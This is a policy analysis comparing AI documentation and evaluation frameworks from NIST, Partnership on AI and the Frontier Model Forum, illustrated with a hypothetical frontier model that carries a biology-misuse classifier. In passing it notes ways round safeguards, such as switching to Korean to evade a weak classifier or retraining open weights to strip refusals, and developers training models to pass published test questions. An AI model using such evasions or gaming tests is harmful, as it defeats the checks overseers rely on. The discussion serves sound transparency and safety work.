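The content only has to let a reader determine whether a given model is the one described. This requirement matters somewhat for an API-only model, because customers can't inspect the weights. If the developer replaced the weights but kept the name and version number, the line would no longer identify the model customers were using.

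The draft only recommends Governance, so a developer can leave it out and still conform. A 150-page system card that reports dozens of test results in chapters on different dangers would not conform if it had no Evaluation field, though the developer could fix that in an afternoon. Conformity is therefore a poor measure of how much information a developer has published.

The default profile raises the minimum slightly. An API-only model has terms of use, so the licence subfield becomes mandatory, along with a short description and a version number for the document itself:

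> **Identifying Descriptors:** Model M, version 1.0, is a general-purpose model that writes, codes and answers questions. This is version 1 of the documentation.
>
> **Usage Rights and Restrictions:** These are in the API terms of service.

The developer would add a retirement date if it had planned one. It might also have to add version details, which the draft makes conditionally required. The draft refers readers to subfields 1.7.1 and 1.7.3 for the condition, but 1.7.1 is about web addresses and 1.7.3 does not exist.

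Elsewhere in the draft, NIST asks for more, saying that a document should be as detailed as its purpose requires. One line about a frontier model plainly falls short of that, but it still conforms because "should" marks a recommendation. A customer could insist on more by contractually requiring the developer to fill in every recommended field. According to a footnote in the draft, an assessment scheme can also treat recommendations as requirements.

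### What a profile can change

Anyone can write a profile that adapts the template to a particular sector, technology, level of risk or region. A profile can raise a top-level field from optional to recommended or required, but cannot lower it. It can also add fields and subfields, make them mandatory under stated conditions, and give instructions on filling them in, including when a developer must leave something out. If a profile always requires a subfield, it must also require the field above it.

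The protection against weakening applies only to the base template, so a trade association could write a profile with fewer requirements than the default one, as long as it kept the mandatory identifying details. A claim of conformity must say whether it refers to the base template or a particular profile. Readers would therefore need to check which profile a developer chose, just as they need to check the scope of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

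In the default model profile, most of the safety information belongs in subfield 6.6, "Risk and Impact Analyses", which covers known vulnerabilities, risks and impacts, with the evidence behind the analysis. A developer who fills it in should describe the known risks that remain and, for generative models, consider whether the model could produce illegal material, such as sexual images of children.

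The template recommends but does not require filling in 6.6, and only if someone has already publicly documented negative impacts and traced them to this model or a similar one. This is a poor condition for rare and severe risks, because nobody can document the effects of an attack that has not happened. General-purpose chatbots have caused enough ordinary harm that Model M's developer would probably meet the condition, but the developer of a first-of-its-kind specialised biology model might not.

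The default dataset profile is stricter under the same condition. If similar datasets have caused publicly documented harm, the developer *must* analyse the dataset's risks. A developer could therefore have to publish a risk analysis for a dataset but not for the model trained on it.

The subfields follow the technical parts of a model, but developers can organise a document by risk instead, putting most of the information in 6.6 and referring to it from the other fields. This would suit frontier developers whose system cards have a chapter for each risk.

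### Model M on the form

Under the base template, the developer could stop after the identifying line. Under the default profile, a developer that wanted to be open might make these entries:

| Subfield | Status for Model M | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 Training Protocol | Optional | Training methods, including training to refuse dangerous requests |
| 6.2 Third-Party Evaluation | Optional | Who tested the model, what they tested and what access they had |
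| 6.5 Evaluation Metrics and Results | Recommended | Scores for writing, coding and question answering |
| 6.6 Risk and Impact Analyses | Recommended | Biology score, lack of an uplift measurement, remaining risk |
| 7.6 Incident Reports | Optional at launch, recommended in later versions | None yet |
| 8.1 Framework Adherence or Compliance | Optional | Safety framework; any ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
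| 8.1.1 Review Processes | Optional | How the developer applied its safety framework to the release decision |

The developer could report the biology score in either subfield 6.5 or 6.6. Subfield 6.5 covers how well a model performs its intended tasks, which could include biology research. The developer could list the score there as an achievement, next to the model's coding results, and write about other risks in 6.6. The document would still conform, because a score alone is not a risk analysis. Readers would see that Model M was good at biology, but not that this had worried its developers.

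The classifier is harder to place because it is not part of the model as the draft defines it. Refusal training is meant to stop the same requests, but it fits under 5.1 because it changes the model's parameters. The developer can mention the classifier in 6.6 as a measure against an identified risk or create a top-level field for it, but the form has no prompt for either.

A document should also label each test result under Evaluation as evidence about the model alone or about the system that includes the classifier. If specialists attacked Model M with the classifier running and failed, that result describes the system, while a biology benchmark score from an earlier run without the classifier describes the model. Without these labels, a reader could credit the model with the classifier's success, a serious mistake for anyone who planned to use the model without the classifier.

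NIST explains that it found no principled way to include some components and exclude others. This is difficult because documentation that covers the classifier might also have to cover the search tool, the hidden instructions that accompany each request and the team that suspends accounts. One possible rule is to include any component the developer relied on when it judged the release acceptable. Model M's classifier would then be included, but its search tool would not. The rule would not help with developers that never made such a judgement, but they are less likely to have a safeguard worth describing.

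### Informativeness and judiciousness

Amironesei and Dunietz list eight qualities that a public document should have. Two of them, informativeness and judiciousness, often conflict. An informative document gives readers as much detail as they need to understand the model and the decisions behind it. A judicious one includes only what is useful to the public and suitable for publication, leaving out private, proprietary or legally restricted information.

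Some of the choices for Model M are fairly easy. The developer can publish the biology score and withhold the requests that the classifier missed.

A harder case would be a classifier that worked well in English but poorly in Korean. A Korean company choosing a model would want to know this, but so would an attacker, who could get around the classifier by switching to Korean. The developer could fix the classifier before publishing the finding. If the fix would take months, the developer could block biology questions in Korean in the meantime and tell customers about the restriction.

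NIST advises organisations to settle such conflicts according to their context and objectives, which include commercial ones. The draft also recommends omitting proprietary information, without weighing the public's interest in it. A developer that regarded an embarrassing red-team report as proprietary could therefore leave it out and still follow the guidance.

The greater problem is that readers may not notice an omission. If a developer cannot disclose a dataset, the default profile recommends describing the characteristics that readers are likely to need, but it has no equivalent advice for withheld test results. A short note would help, such as "The developer withheld one set of results because they could assist an attacker." It would reveal little to attackers, and readers could ask who had seen the results.

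### A profile for catastrophic risk

NIST mentions levels of risk as a possible basis for profiles. A profile for catastrophic risk would need to make mandatory much of what the draft leaves optional, and to cover safeguards outside the model. The existing rules would allow something like this:

| Part of the form | Change | What the developer would have to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6.1 Version Identifier | Now required | A new identifier whenever the weights change |
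| 6.2 Third-Party Evaluation | Now required | Who tested the model, for how long and with what access, or a statement that no outsider did |
| 6.6 Risk and Impact Analyses | Now required, with a subfield for each danger | The threat considered, test results and their uncertainty, comparison with existing tools, and remaining risk |
| Safeguards | New field, required if the release depends on them | Each safeguard outside the model, and the evidence that it works |
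| Release decision | New field, required | The limit on risk, when the developer set it, and why the model met it |
| Every field | New rule on omissions | What kind of information is missing, why, and whether any outsider has seen it |

Since the profile would require 6.2 and 6.6, it would also have to require the Evaluation field. Stating that no outsider tested the model matters because a blank could mean that nobody did, or that someone did and found a problem.

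Part of Model M's entry might read:

> **Release decision.** Before training, the developer decided not to release the model if it could give a novice complete instructions for making a biological weapon. Benchmarks could not rule this out for the model alone, but specialists who attacked the model with its classifier running obtained only fragments of such instructions. The developer has not measured uplift. It withheld the test questions and the requests that the classifier missed because they could help an attacker. Government evaluators have seen both.

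This takes less than a page, and most of it comes from records that a developer following NIST's misuse guidelines would already have. The date of the limit could come from the controlled documents that ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

The profile would also have to define which models it covers. A size threshold would be easy to check but would miss small, specialised biology models. A rule based on test results would catch them, but only if their developers ran the tests. The best option may be to cover any model that either exceeds a certain size or receives special training in a dangerous field.

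Adoption would remain voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could choose the base template and still truthfully claim to conform to NIST's standard. The profile would therefore have the most effect if large customers specifically asked for it.

### Comments on the drafts

Comments on the July draft were due by 16 September 2026, but ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) notes that NIST may still use later comments when it contributes to the formal standards process. Responses to the 2025 outline show the likely main disagreements.

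BSA (2025), a software industry group, was concerned that the outline might not achieve its goals. It asked for a tiered approach to transparency, better protection of proprietary information, and a standard that would complement existing transparency efforts. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) was more positive and praised the outline for distinguishing between audiences. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, wanted clearer guidance on implementation, data governance and documenting whole systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*.

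The July draft suits the industry groups better. It covers only public documents, so it has no tiers for different audiences, but developers can choose between the base template and more detailed profiles. It lists protecting proprietary information among the outcomes organisations should consider, and it requires very little disclosure. The request for system-level guidance has had less effect so far. NIST kept systems out of scope, although its question to reviewers about classifiers suggests it might reconsider part of that decision.

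The government's switch from "AI" to "SI" could complicate the final version because, according to NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the switch also applies to reports. NIST wrote the draft using ISO's terms and plans to take its definition of an "AI system" from ISO/IEC 22989. If the final version has to say "SI", INCITS/AI or SC 42 will probably have to change the term back to "AI".

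### The companion outline on testing

The second zero draft is about testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which NIST shortens to TEVV. The agency released an outline in July 2025 and, as NIST (2025) announced, invited comments until 12 September. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) tries to give the four terms consistent meanings:

| Term | Meaning in the outline | Example for Model M |
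|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Determining how far something meets defined criteria | Deciding whether the model is safe enough to release |
| Testing | One method of evaluation, with a strict and repeatable procedure | Running the biology benchmark |
| Verification | Evaluation against a specification | Checking that the classifier blocks the share of dangerous requests the developer specified |
| Validation | Evaluation against the needs of a particular use | Checking that the model, with its classifier, answers a hospital's questions reliably |

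A developer can verify its classifier without validating it. For example, the classifier might block 99% of dangerous test requests, as specified, but also block so many harmless questions that a hospital could not use the model.

The planned standard is a general framework that will not prescribe particular methods, because NIST thinks the field is changing too quickly. NIST is firmer about reporting, and says a report should explain what the evaluators could and could not measure, how accurate and general the results are, which circumstances affected them, and why the evaluators made their main choices. A report on Model M would therefore state that nobody had measured uplift. A developer could follow the same list when filling in the Evaluation field of the documentation template.

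The two projects are less consistent on scope. In the testing outline, NIST warns that assessing a system's security by looking only at the model would miss important parts, such as the infrastructure. The documentation draft covers only the model. A developer that followed both would test Model M together with its classifier but have no standard field for the result.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) raised the same distinction between models and systems. Developers usually add safeguards to a model before deploying it, so the resulting system may behave differently and need different tests. The Forum asked NIST to define both terms and give guidance for each. Frontier companies therefore support evaluating safeguards separately, which strengthens the case for a Safeguards field in the template.

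The Forum's main request was a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose AI. It gave the example of a program that detects pneumonia in X-rays, for which the possible inputs, outputs and risks are well understood. Nobody can list in advance everything that a model like Model M might do, so its testers have to start by imagining threats. The Forum also wanted the standard to:

- compare a model's risk with that of existing tools, including tools that do not use AI;
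- set out how to involve specialists, such as virologists with laboratory experience;
- separate tests that guide development from tests that check conformity to a standard;
- extend existing ISO/IEC standards without replacing them.

The argument for separate guidance is convincing, because a test plan that suits the X-ray program would miss most of what matters about Model M. But the Forum, whose member companies make the models the appendix would cover, recommended that NIST draw on the Forum's own technical reports, among other emerging practices. NIST could start from those reports and ask outside biologists and security researchers what is missing from them.

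The comparison with existing tools also needs a fixed reference point. If each company compares its new model with its rivals' latest releases, every model can look only slightly more dangerous than the last while total risk keeps growing. A standard could avoid this by also requiring a comparison with what a novice could do without any AI.

At the end of July 2026, NIST's project page still listed only an outline for the testing draft. In August, the agency released a separate document, NIST AI 200-2, with a four-stage method for organisations to design their own evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this method with one-size-fits-all tests. Organisations may learn more about their own needs from custom evaluations, but the results in different developers' documents would be harder to compare, even if every developer used the same form.

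## Partnership on AI's tiers by model and release type

Partnership on AI (PAI) varies the amount of documentation with a model's capability and how the developer releases it, whereas NIST's draft template has the same fields for every model. Under PAI's approach, the maker of a music generator would write far less than the maker of Model M. This works fairly well for models behind an API. It works badly for frontier models with open weights, because PAI advises developers to hold back from open release but doesn't specify what to document if they go ahead.

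### The grid

Developers use Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* through a web page. They choose a type of model and a type of release, and the page displays the guidelines for that combination. PAI distinguishes three types of model:

- **Specialised** models do one narrow task and have less potential for harm. PAI's example is music generation.
- **Advanced narrow and general-purpose** models include chatbots, image generators and coding assistants. This type also covers narrow models that could do serious damage, such as voice imitators and some biology models. PAI's examples include GPT-4 and Claude.
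- **Frontier** models are general-purpose models that significantly advance on the state of the art.

Partnership on AI also defines four types of release. In an open release, the developer publishes at least the weights. In a restricted release, people can use the model only through an API or a hosted service. In a closed release, only the developer's staff and a few outside testers can use the model. A research release shares a technique or demonstration that would need much more work before commercial use.

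The twelve combinations draw on a common list of 22 guidelines:

| Model type | Open | Restricted | Research | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 10 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| General-purpose | 19 | 19 | 10 | 5 |
| Frontier | No list | 22 | 13 | 8 |

Most guidelines contain both baseline practices, which PAI suggests as the minimum, and recommended practices, which go further. A few contain only recommended practices. For example, PAI recommends that developers of specialised open models monitor what happens to the models after release, but sets no baseline for this.

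In its October 2023 summary, Partnership on AI said its guidance was more extensive for more capable and more available models. This is broadly true of capability, but it is true of availability only up to API release. A general-purpose model gets 19 guidelines whether its release is restricted or open, and a specialised model gets one fewer if it is open. Some of this makes sense, because a developer can't limit access to weights that anyone can download. But the guideline that specialised open models lose is about helping outsiders inspect the model and its training data, which open developers could do more easily than anyone else.

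PAI encourages developers to go through the guidance again after a significant update, meaning one that drastically improves the model, poses new risks or meaningfully widens its uses. PAI's examples are adding video to a text-only model and connecting a model to live databases. Letting Model M run code would probably count. A slight improvement would not count, so a series of them could produce a much more capable model without triggering a review.

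### Three cells compared

| Document | Specialised, open | General-purpose, open | Frontier, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of internal tests | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Records of outside tests | Not included | Baseline | Baseline, with a harm exception |
| Public "key ingredient list" | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline, with a harm exception |
| Public test methods and results | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
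| Advice for downstream developers on uses and limits | Recommended | Baseline | Baseline |
| Pre-systems card | Not included | Not included | Baseline |
| Safety case | Not included | Not included | Recommended |
| Incident reporting | Not included | Baseline | Baseline |
| Periodic transparency reports | Not included | Recommended | Recommended |

PAI's key ingredient list is a public summary of what went into a model. It "can include" the computing power used in training, the number of parameters, the architecture, the approach to training data, and documentation of the datasets and the model. Because PAI wrote "can", a developer could publish only the parameter count and the architecture and still say it had followed the practice.

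PAI is firmer about tests. Even the developer of a specialised open model should keep records of its test methods, results and limitations, and of what it did about any problems. For every pre-release evaluation, it should publish the methods, criteria and results, along with any limitations and gaps. The same baseline practice appears in every cell that has a list, except the closed ones. This goes much further on public documentation than NIST's Generative AI Profile, which does not include publishing pre-release test results. Under PAI's guidance, Model M's developer should disclose the missing uplift measurement as a gap.

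Downstream documentation, which is for companies that build on the model, covers intended uses, limitations, ways to reduce risk, and safe development practices. For specialised open models, the baseline is only that whatever documentation exists should follow industry standards.

For incidents, the baseline is to set up secure channels through which staff and outsiders can report problems, and to notify "appropriate regulators and partners" of critical incidents "according to established criteria". PAI doesn't supply the criteria, and it notes that baseline practices are still emerging. PAI also recommends publishing periodic transparency reports with aggregated figures on how people use the model and how often they break the rules. These reports are supposed to follow an agreed standard, and the baseline is only to take part in efforts to agree on it, so a developer could meet the baseline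 without publishing a report.

PAI's guidance adds some documentation as models become more capable, but it also removes some. For frontier models, it drops dataset documentation from the ingredient list, and architecture and training methods from the separate list of details to disclose, although architecture remains a possible ingredient. Readers would therefore learn more about how a frontier model was planned and tested, and possibly less about how it was built.

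### The pre-systems card and the safety case

A pre-systems card sets out a developer's plans before research on a frontier model begins. It covers the planned approach to training data, tests and safety evaluations, responsible AI practices, and the development team. The developer updates the card as plans change and submits it to regulators where the law requires it. PAI also recommends sharing it with independent experts.

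Such a card could settle some arguments that a system card cannot. Suppose Model M's card had contained this entry:

> **Biology.** The developer will run benchmarks on each smaller trial version and on the final model. If the final score does not rule out serious help to a novice, the developer will measure uplift before release.

Anyone who compared this with the system card would see that the developer got the worrying score and then skipped its planned study. The developer might have had good reasons for skipping it, but would have to explain them.

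The baseline practices have two weaknesses. First, the listed contents do not include a limit on acceptable risk, so a developer could describe every test in the card without stating which result would stop a release. Second, PAI describes the card's purpose as disclosure, but none of the practices involves publishing it. Where no regulator requires the card, a developer could keep it private. The developer could also overwrite the original plan when updating the card, since PAI does not ask it to keep earlier versions. The document controls in ISO/IEC 42001 would help here.

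PAI also recommends a written safety case explaining why the model is "safe enough to develop", though researchers often use the term for an argument about deployment. For Model M, a PAI safety case might discuss whether thieves could steal the weights during training and what the smaller trial versions could do, but it would not have to defend the later decision to release the model.

PAI's versions of the guidance differ on whether closed frontier models need a card. The website lists the card's practices for these models under the heading on security vulnerabilities, apparently by mistake. PAI's separate 2024 checklist lists the security practices under that heading and omits the card. Under the checklist, developers are also meant to feed their test records into public reporting "per guidance below", but no such guidance follows.

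### Model M in the frontier cell

Model M clearly belongs in the general-purpose type or higher, because one of the questions for that type is whether a model could facilitate a biological attack. Whether it counts as frontier is less clear. On PAI's website, a model is frontier if any one of these is true: it is significantly more advanced than others, it needed vastly more computing power, it learns by itself better than current AI, or it can act directly in the real world. In doubtful cases, PAI tells developers to "choose the model type of higher capability", so the developer chooses frontier. It chooses restricted release because customers have only API access.

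This leads to the only cell with all 22 guidelines, which Partnership on AI also published as a checklist in 2024. The developer's documents might look like this:

| Document | Status | Entry for Model M |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-systems card | Baseline | Planned data, tests and team, including the biology benchmarks |
| Safety case | Recommended | Why training the model was acceptable |
| Record of each trial version | Recommended | Biology scores of smaller versions, and what the developer changed |
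| Key ingredient list | Baseline | Computing power, parameters, architecture and approach to data |
| Public test report | Baseline | Biology score and method; no uplift measurement; red-team results for the classifier |
| Downstream documentation | Baseline | Which biology questions the classifier blocks, and advice for customers who do legitimate research |
| Incident notices | Baseline | A reliable way past the classifier, reported to regulators and partners |
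| Transparency report | Recommended | Number of blocked requests and suspended accounts |

The cell explicitly allows a developer to leave out parts of its key ingredient list, or of its reporting on outside evaluations, where sharing findings "carries sufficient risk of harm". Elsewhere in the grid, these two exceptions appear only for frontier research releases. Neither covers commercial secrecy, whereas NIST's draft template recommends omitting proprietary information.

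The exceptions fit the material badly. Ingredients such as the parameter count are not findings, and publishing them seems unlikely to help an attacker. Some results of Model M's biology tests could be dangerous to publish, but the baseline practice on publishing test methods and results has no exception. Read literally, the practices also conflict, because under one the developer may withhold an outside expert's list of requests that got past the classifier, while under another it should disclose the results of external evaluations. PAI surely did not intend developers to publish such a list.

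PAI does not define "sufficient" risk or say who should judge it, and a developer that uses an exception does not have to tell readers that something is missing.

### Openly released frontier models

For a frontier model with open weights, PAI's website has two short paragraphs of advice and no guidelines. PAI recommends that developers "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" until they have confidence in their risk management. Open access "may become viable" if developers demonstrate adequate safeguards.

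*Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, summarised PAI's guidance as a recommendation against open release for the most capable models. That is a fair summary of the short-term advice, but it leaves out the possibility of open release later. PAI does not specify what would demonstrate adequate safeguards for that later release, or who would have to be convinced.

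For example, the case for releasing Model M through an API depends on a classifier that runs on the developer's servers. Anyone who downloaded the weights could run them without that classifier and remove the model's refusals through further training. A year of safe API access would therefore be weak evidence that an open release would be safe. The developer would need different evidence, such as tests in which specialists retrain the model to be as dangerous as possible.

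PAI could have listed that evidence, since its general-purpose cells for open and research releases already include a baseline practice of testing whether further training can undo the safety features. A developer planning an open frontier release could borrow the general-purpose open list, which is much better than nothing, but that list has no pre-systems card or safety case. The riskiest combination in the grid therefore comes with the least documentation.

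*Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when or how to release advanced models openly, and proposed tiers in which the degree of openness depends on a rigorous risk assessment. By contrast, *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, warned that using speculative risks to keep the best models behind paywalls could create "digital feudalism". Both positions would benefit from better records, including for people who think the risks are exaggerated, because published tests could show whether they are right.

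### Choosing your own tier

PAI's definitions contain no numbers, and nobody checks the developer's choice, so a company could pick whichever tier suited it. At the launch, Partnership on AI presented the tiers as definitions that the field had lacked. More than a year later, Pratt and Tanjaya noted in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, another PAI publication, that people still disagreed about how to assess capability and which thresholds should apply.

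The effect of relabelling a model depends on how it is released. If Model M's developer called it general-purpose instead of frontier, the guidelines on iterating from smaller versions, the pre-systems card and severe labour market risks would no longer apply. The harm exceptions would also no longer apply, so the developer would nominally have to publish slightly more about its tests. Readers would lose little apart from the card. For an open release, the same relabelling replaces advice to hold back the release with a 19-item list for going ahead with it.

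The frontier type is also defined relative to other models. Suppose one company releases a breakthrough model through an API, and a rival matches it two months later. The rival's model does not significantly advance the state of the art, so unless it meets one of the other criteria, the rival could treat it as general-purpose and publish the weights, even though it is as dangerous as the first. Comparing a new model with existing ones makes sense if those are open, because another open model adds little risk, but much less sense if they are closed and their developers can still cut off a user or fix a safeguard.

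According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI approved its open model GPT-OSS partly because it was less capable than the leading closed models, including OpenAI's own GPT-5, released two days later. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that such a standard keeps changing, is set by internal frameworks without outside oversight, and requires readers to take the company's word for it.

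PAI's rule for doubtful cases only partly solves the problem of classifying models. A tool that designs proteins works in a narrow domain, which suggests the specialised type, but it could help with a biological attack, which suggests the general-purpose type. The rule correctly treats it as general-purpose. The criterion about acting in the real world also moves models into higher categories. Many current products let a model send emails or run commands, so the website's wording would classify quite a few ordinary assistants as frontier models.

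But the rule works only if developers admit to being in doubt, and it covers the type of model, not the type of release. A company could call its new chatbot a "research preview" and, if it judged that one of the research criteria applied, follow 10 guidelines instead of 19. The definition of a closed release has also become less clear. On PAI's website, it means access for staff and a few testers before any public release. *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*, a PAI post from November 2024, also includes models built directly into a company's products. Under that definition, a frontier model that ranked posts for millions of social network users might count as closed and need no public report.

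Developers could remove much of the suspicion by publishing which tier they chose and why. Model M's developer might write, "We treated this as a frontier model because we could not rule out that it would seriously help a novice." A rival that put a similar model in a lower tier would then be expected to explain why.

### Adapters, hosts and application developers

The 2023 guidance is for the organisations that train models. After public comments, PAI widened it to other companies, starting with a workshop that it held with GitHub in April 2024. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024), in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, describe 15 strategies from the workshop: ten to prevent harm, two to detect it and three to respond. They divide the work among four groups:

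- model providers, who train the model;
- model adapters, who fine-tune it for a purpose such as medicine;
- hosting services, such as Hugging Face, which distribute models or run them for users;
- application developers, who build products on it.

The division is useful because the company that knows how an open model was trained may not know who is using it. An application developer can monitor its own users and report incidents. A host that runs the model online can also see misuse, but not by people who download the model and run it themselves. For this reason, Partnership on AI's 2024 checklist for open general-purpose models suggests that hosts, instead of the original provider, should consider publishing transparency reports about them.

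The extension also gives hosts a new role in reviewing documentation. Before accepting an upload, they could check that the model's documentation is complete and clear, gives downstream users adequate advice, and contains evidence of proper testing. They could also publish the criteria they use. This check might be the most effective idea in the extension, since a provider that ignores voluntary guidance may still want its model on a popular site. PAI acknowledges that reviews before upload are hard to fit with the iterative development common in software, and that a host that vets everything might start to look like a publisher instead of a neutral platform.

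If Model M's developer later released an open version, a hospital software company might fine-tune it and a host might distribute the result. The developer would supply a model card and safety advice, and the software company would test its own version and add filters for medical use. The host would review both sets of documents and accept reports of abuse. PAI notes that nobody could recall copies already downloaded.

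The extension is looser than the original guidance. Most of its strategies use "can" or "could", and the open checklist names a main and a supporting actor for each strategy instead of sorting practices into baseline and recommended. It also omits a key ingredient list and a general practice of publishing test results, both of which are baseline practices in the website's version of the same cell. A developer that claims to follow PAI's guidance for open models should therefore specify which version it means.

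### Documenting effects after release

Most of the documents above describe a model before anyone uses it. Pratt and Tanjaya's report, published in 2025, builds on the guidance's practices for transparency reporting and covers what happens afterwards. They describe four practices and checked how far 12 developers had adopted them by November 2024:

| Practice | Possible contents for Model M | Adoption in November 2024 |
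|---|---|---|
| Share usage information | Share of use by country, sector and task, including high-risk sectors | Low or none |
| Enable and share research on effects on society | Energy use, effects on jobs, access for outside researchers | Low for reporting effects, medium for research access, high for funding commitments |
| Report incidents and disclose policy violations | Attempts to get weapons advice, accounts suspended, fixes made | Medium for monitoring, low for sharing summaries, none for systematic reports to a third party |
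| Share user feedback | Complaints about wrongly blocked questions, and the response | High for having a feedback channel, medium for summaries, low for explaining what happens next |

"High" means more than half of the developers had adopted a process, and "low" means three or fewer had, or that adoption was only partial. Pratt and Tanjaya didn't grade the quality of the processes, so a developer that offered only an email address for complaints could count as having a feedback channel.

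The third row matters most for safety. Many developers already monitored for misuse but told the public little about what they found. Model M's developer would know within weeks of launch how often people tried to get past its classifier and how often they succeeded. Those two numbers would help outsiders judge the release more than another benchmark score would, and publishing them as totals would reveal nothing about individual users.

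Pratt and Tanjaya found significant progress only where companies had a business reason, such as collecting feedback to train better models. They identify five obstacles:

- There are no agreed definitions or templates, even for what counts as a serious incident.
- The companies that hold the data may be unable to share it, because of privacy rules or contracts.
- Disclosure can expose trade secrets or invite lawsuits.
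- No central body collects the reports.
- Providers of open models have little contact with the people who use them.

Their remedies include formal technical standards, for which they point to ISO/IEC and NIST, and rules from policymakers where companies' interests conflict with the public's. They also accept that some information should go only to trusted recipients. A full report on a flaw that exposes users' data, for example, could itself violate those users' privacy.

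PAI assessed 13 organisations against the four practices in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026).

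## The Frontier Model Forum's tiers by audience

The Frontier Model Forum sorts the details of a safety test by who may see them, whereas Partnership on AI's tiers ask developers to write more documents for more capable models. The Forum divides the results of a single biology test among the public, a trusted network and the few people who have to act on them. It is more specific than NIST, ISO or Partnership on AI about what could be dangerous to publish. But its tiers cover only tests, so they have no clear place for Model M's classifier or the decision to release the model, and nobody checks whether a developer has withheld too much.

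### Three audiences for one test

The tiers come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), a brief on benchmarks, red teaming and uplift studies in biology. The Forum discussed them with outside experts and describes them as its member companies' preliminary thinking.

| Tier | Who sees it | Usual contents | Contents that may move, depending on the results |
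|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Anyone | Research question, field of biology, general method, profile of any human participants, full methods and scores for public benchmarks, limitations | Models tested, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings |
| 2. Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors | Detailed methods | Full threat models, detailed analysis of the results, how testers enhanced the model |
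| 3. Private | The developer and others who need the information to act, sometimes including government agencies | Training data, private test datasets | Specific vulnerabilities in the model |

Even in the public tier, a developer that uses a private benchmark reports the model's accuracy, a general level of risk before and after mitigation, and one example question with any dangerous detail removed, such as the name of a virus. If people took part in the test, the developer also reports how well they did.

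The Forum would share detailed methods with trusted networks. For uplift studies, it would either limit them to those networks or keep them fully private. The public might learn, for example, that 100 novices took part and roughly how much the model helped them, but not enough to repeat the study. NIST's misuse guidelines, by contrast, recommend giving enough detail for others to reproduce the work. For the most severe threats, the Forum advises mostly withholding full threat models even from trusted networks.

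Developers can share vulnerabilities more widely once they have fixed them, or after a set period such as 12 months. Training data stays private, though a developer may want to announce that it left out virology data, for example.

Eight of the 18 items can change tier depending on the results. In footnotes, the Forum adds that the results may lead a developer to withhold the exact field of biology or details about the participants. A developer could therefore commit before a test to publishing its general method and its limitations, but not its main findings.

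### Information hazards and attention hazards

The Forum gives two reasons for secrecy. An information hazard is the harm that true information, such as a working method for growing a virus, can do in the wrong hands. An attention hazard is the harm of pointing people towards something they could have found but had not thought of. For example, a headline about Model M beating every rival at troubleshooting virus cultures contains no instructions, but an attacker can learn from it which model to use.

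Developers can often remove an information hazard by cutting a name or a number, but an attention hazard is harder to remove because it comes from mentioning the subject at all. It is also an easier excuse for silence, since almost any report of a dangerous capability draws attention to it. Attention hazards are a weak reason to avoid discussing the general idea that AI might help someone make a biological weapon, which many developers already discuss in their published safety frameworks, but a much stronger reason not to disclose a specific weakness in one model.

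The Forum's rule for doubtful cases is that developers share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so creates no hazard. NIST's misuse guidelines instead recommend publishing as much about evaluations as public safety allows. Under either rule, developers would withhold a recipe for a pathogen and publish a score on a public benchmark. For material between these extremes, the Forum's rule is more restrictive.

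A third reason for secrecy is that published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, and a dishonest developer can deliberately train its model to pass them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from July 2024, suggests publishing some of the prompts and hiding the rest. For example, Model M's developer could publish 40 harmless questions out of 400. If a later model did far better on those 40 than on the hidden 360, it would probably have memorised them.

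### The dispute over enhancements

Testers usually try to get the best performance they can out of a model, for instance by giving it tools, better prompts or extra training. The Forum calls these model enhancements. According to a footnote in the brief on tiers, many experts wanted developers to disclose them publicly, but there was not enough agreement to put them in the public tier. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing the number of hours spent or general principles such as the use of tools. But its table puts even "high-level" enhancements in the trusted tier.

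This matters because a low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers hardly tried. Suppose two developers each report 40% on the same virology benchmark. The first asked every question once, and the second spent 300 hours on prompts, tools and extra training. The second score is far better evidence of what the model can't do, but a reader without these details would treat the two scores as equal.

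The argument for secrecy is that attackers could also use a good method for getting more out of a model. This applies to prompts and tools, which anyone can use, but less to extra training on an API-only model if customers can't train the model themselves. Model M's developer could probably describe its extra training in general terms at little risk.

### Claims that a model lacks a capability

The Forum reports that some experts want more openness in every category when a developer claims that a model can't do something dangerous (an "inability safety claim"). If the model lacks the capability, details of the test are of little use to an attacker, and outsiders need them to check the claim. If the model has crossed a threshold, the developer might publish only the overall level of risk and keep most of the potentially harmful information private.

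The first half of this view is sound, because a developer can easily claim inability by mistake. In its technical report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Forum warns that a model which fails a test with today's tools may pass with later ones. Outsiders would most need details of the enhancements the developer tried, so a developer that claims inability has a good reason to publish them. Publishing them still carries some risk, because a technique that failed on this model might work on a stronger one.

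The other half has the awkward consequence that readers can infer danger from a thin report. Suppose ten developers each release a model, and two of the models have crossed a threshold. If the eight developers with safer models publish full reports and the other two publish one line each, readers can tell which two models are dangerous. If four of the eight also publish only one line, out of laziness or commercial secrecy, a model with a one-line report has only a one-in-three chance of being dangerous.

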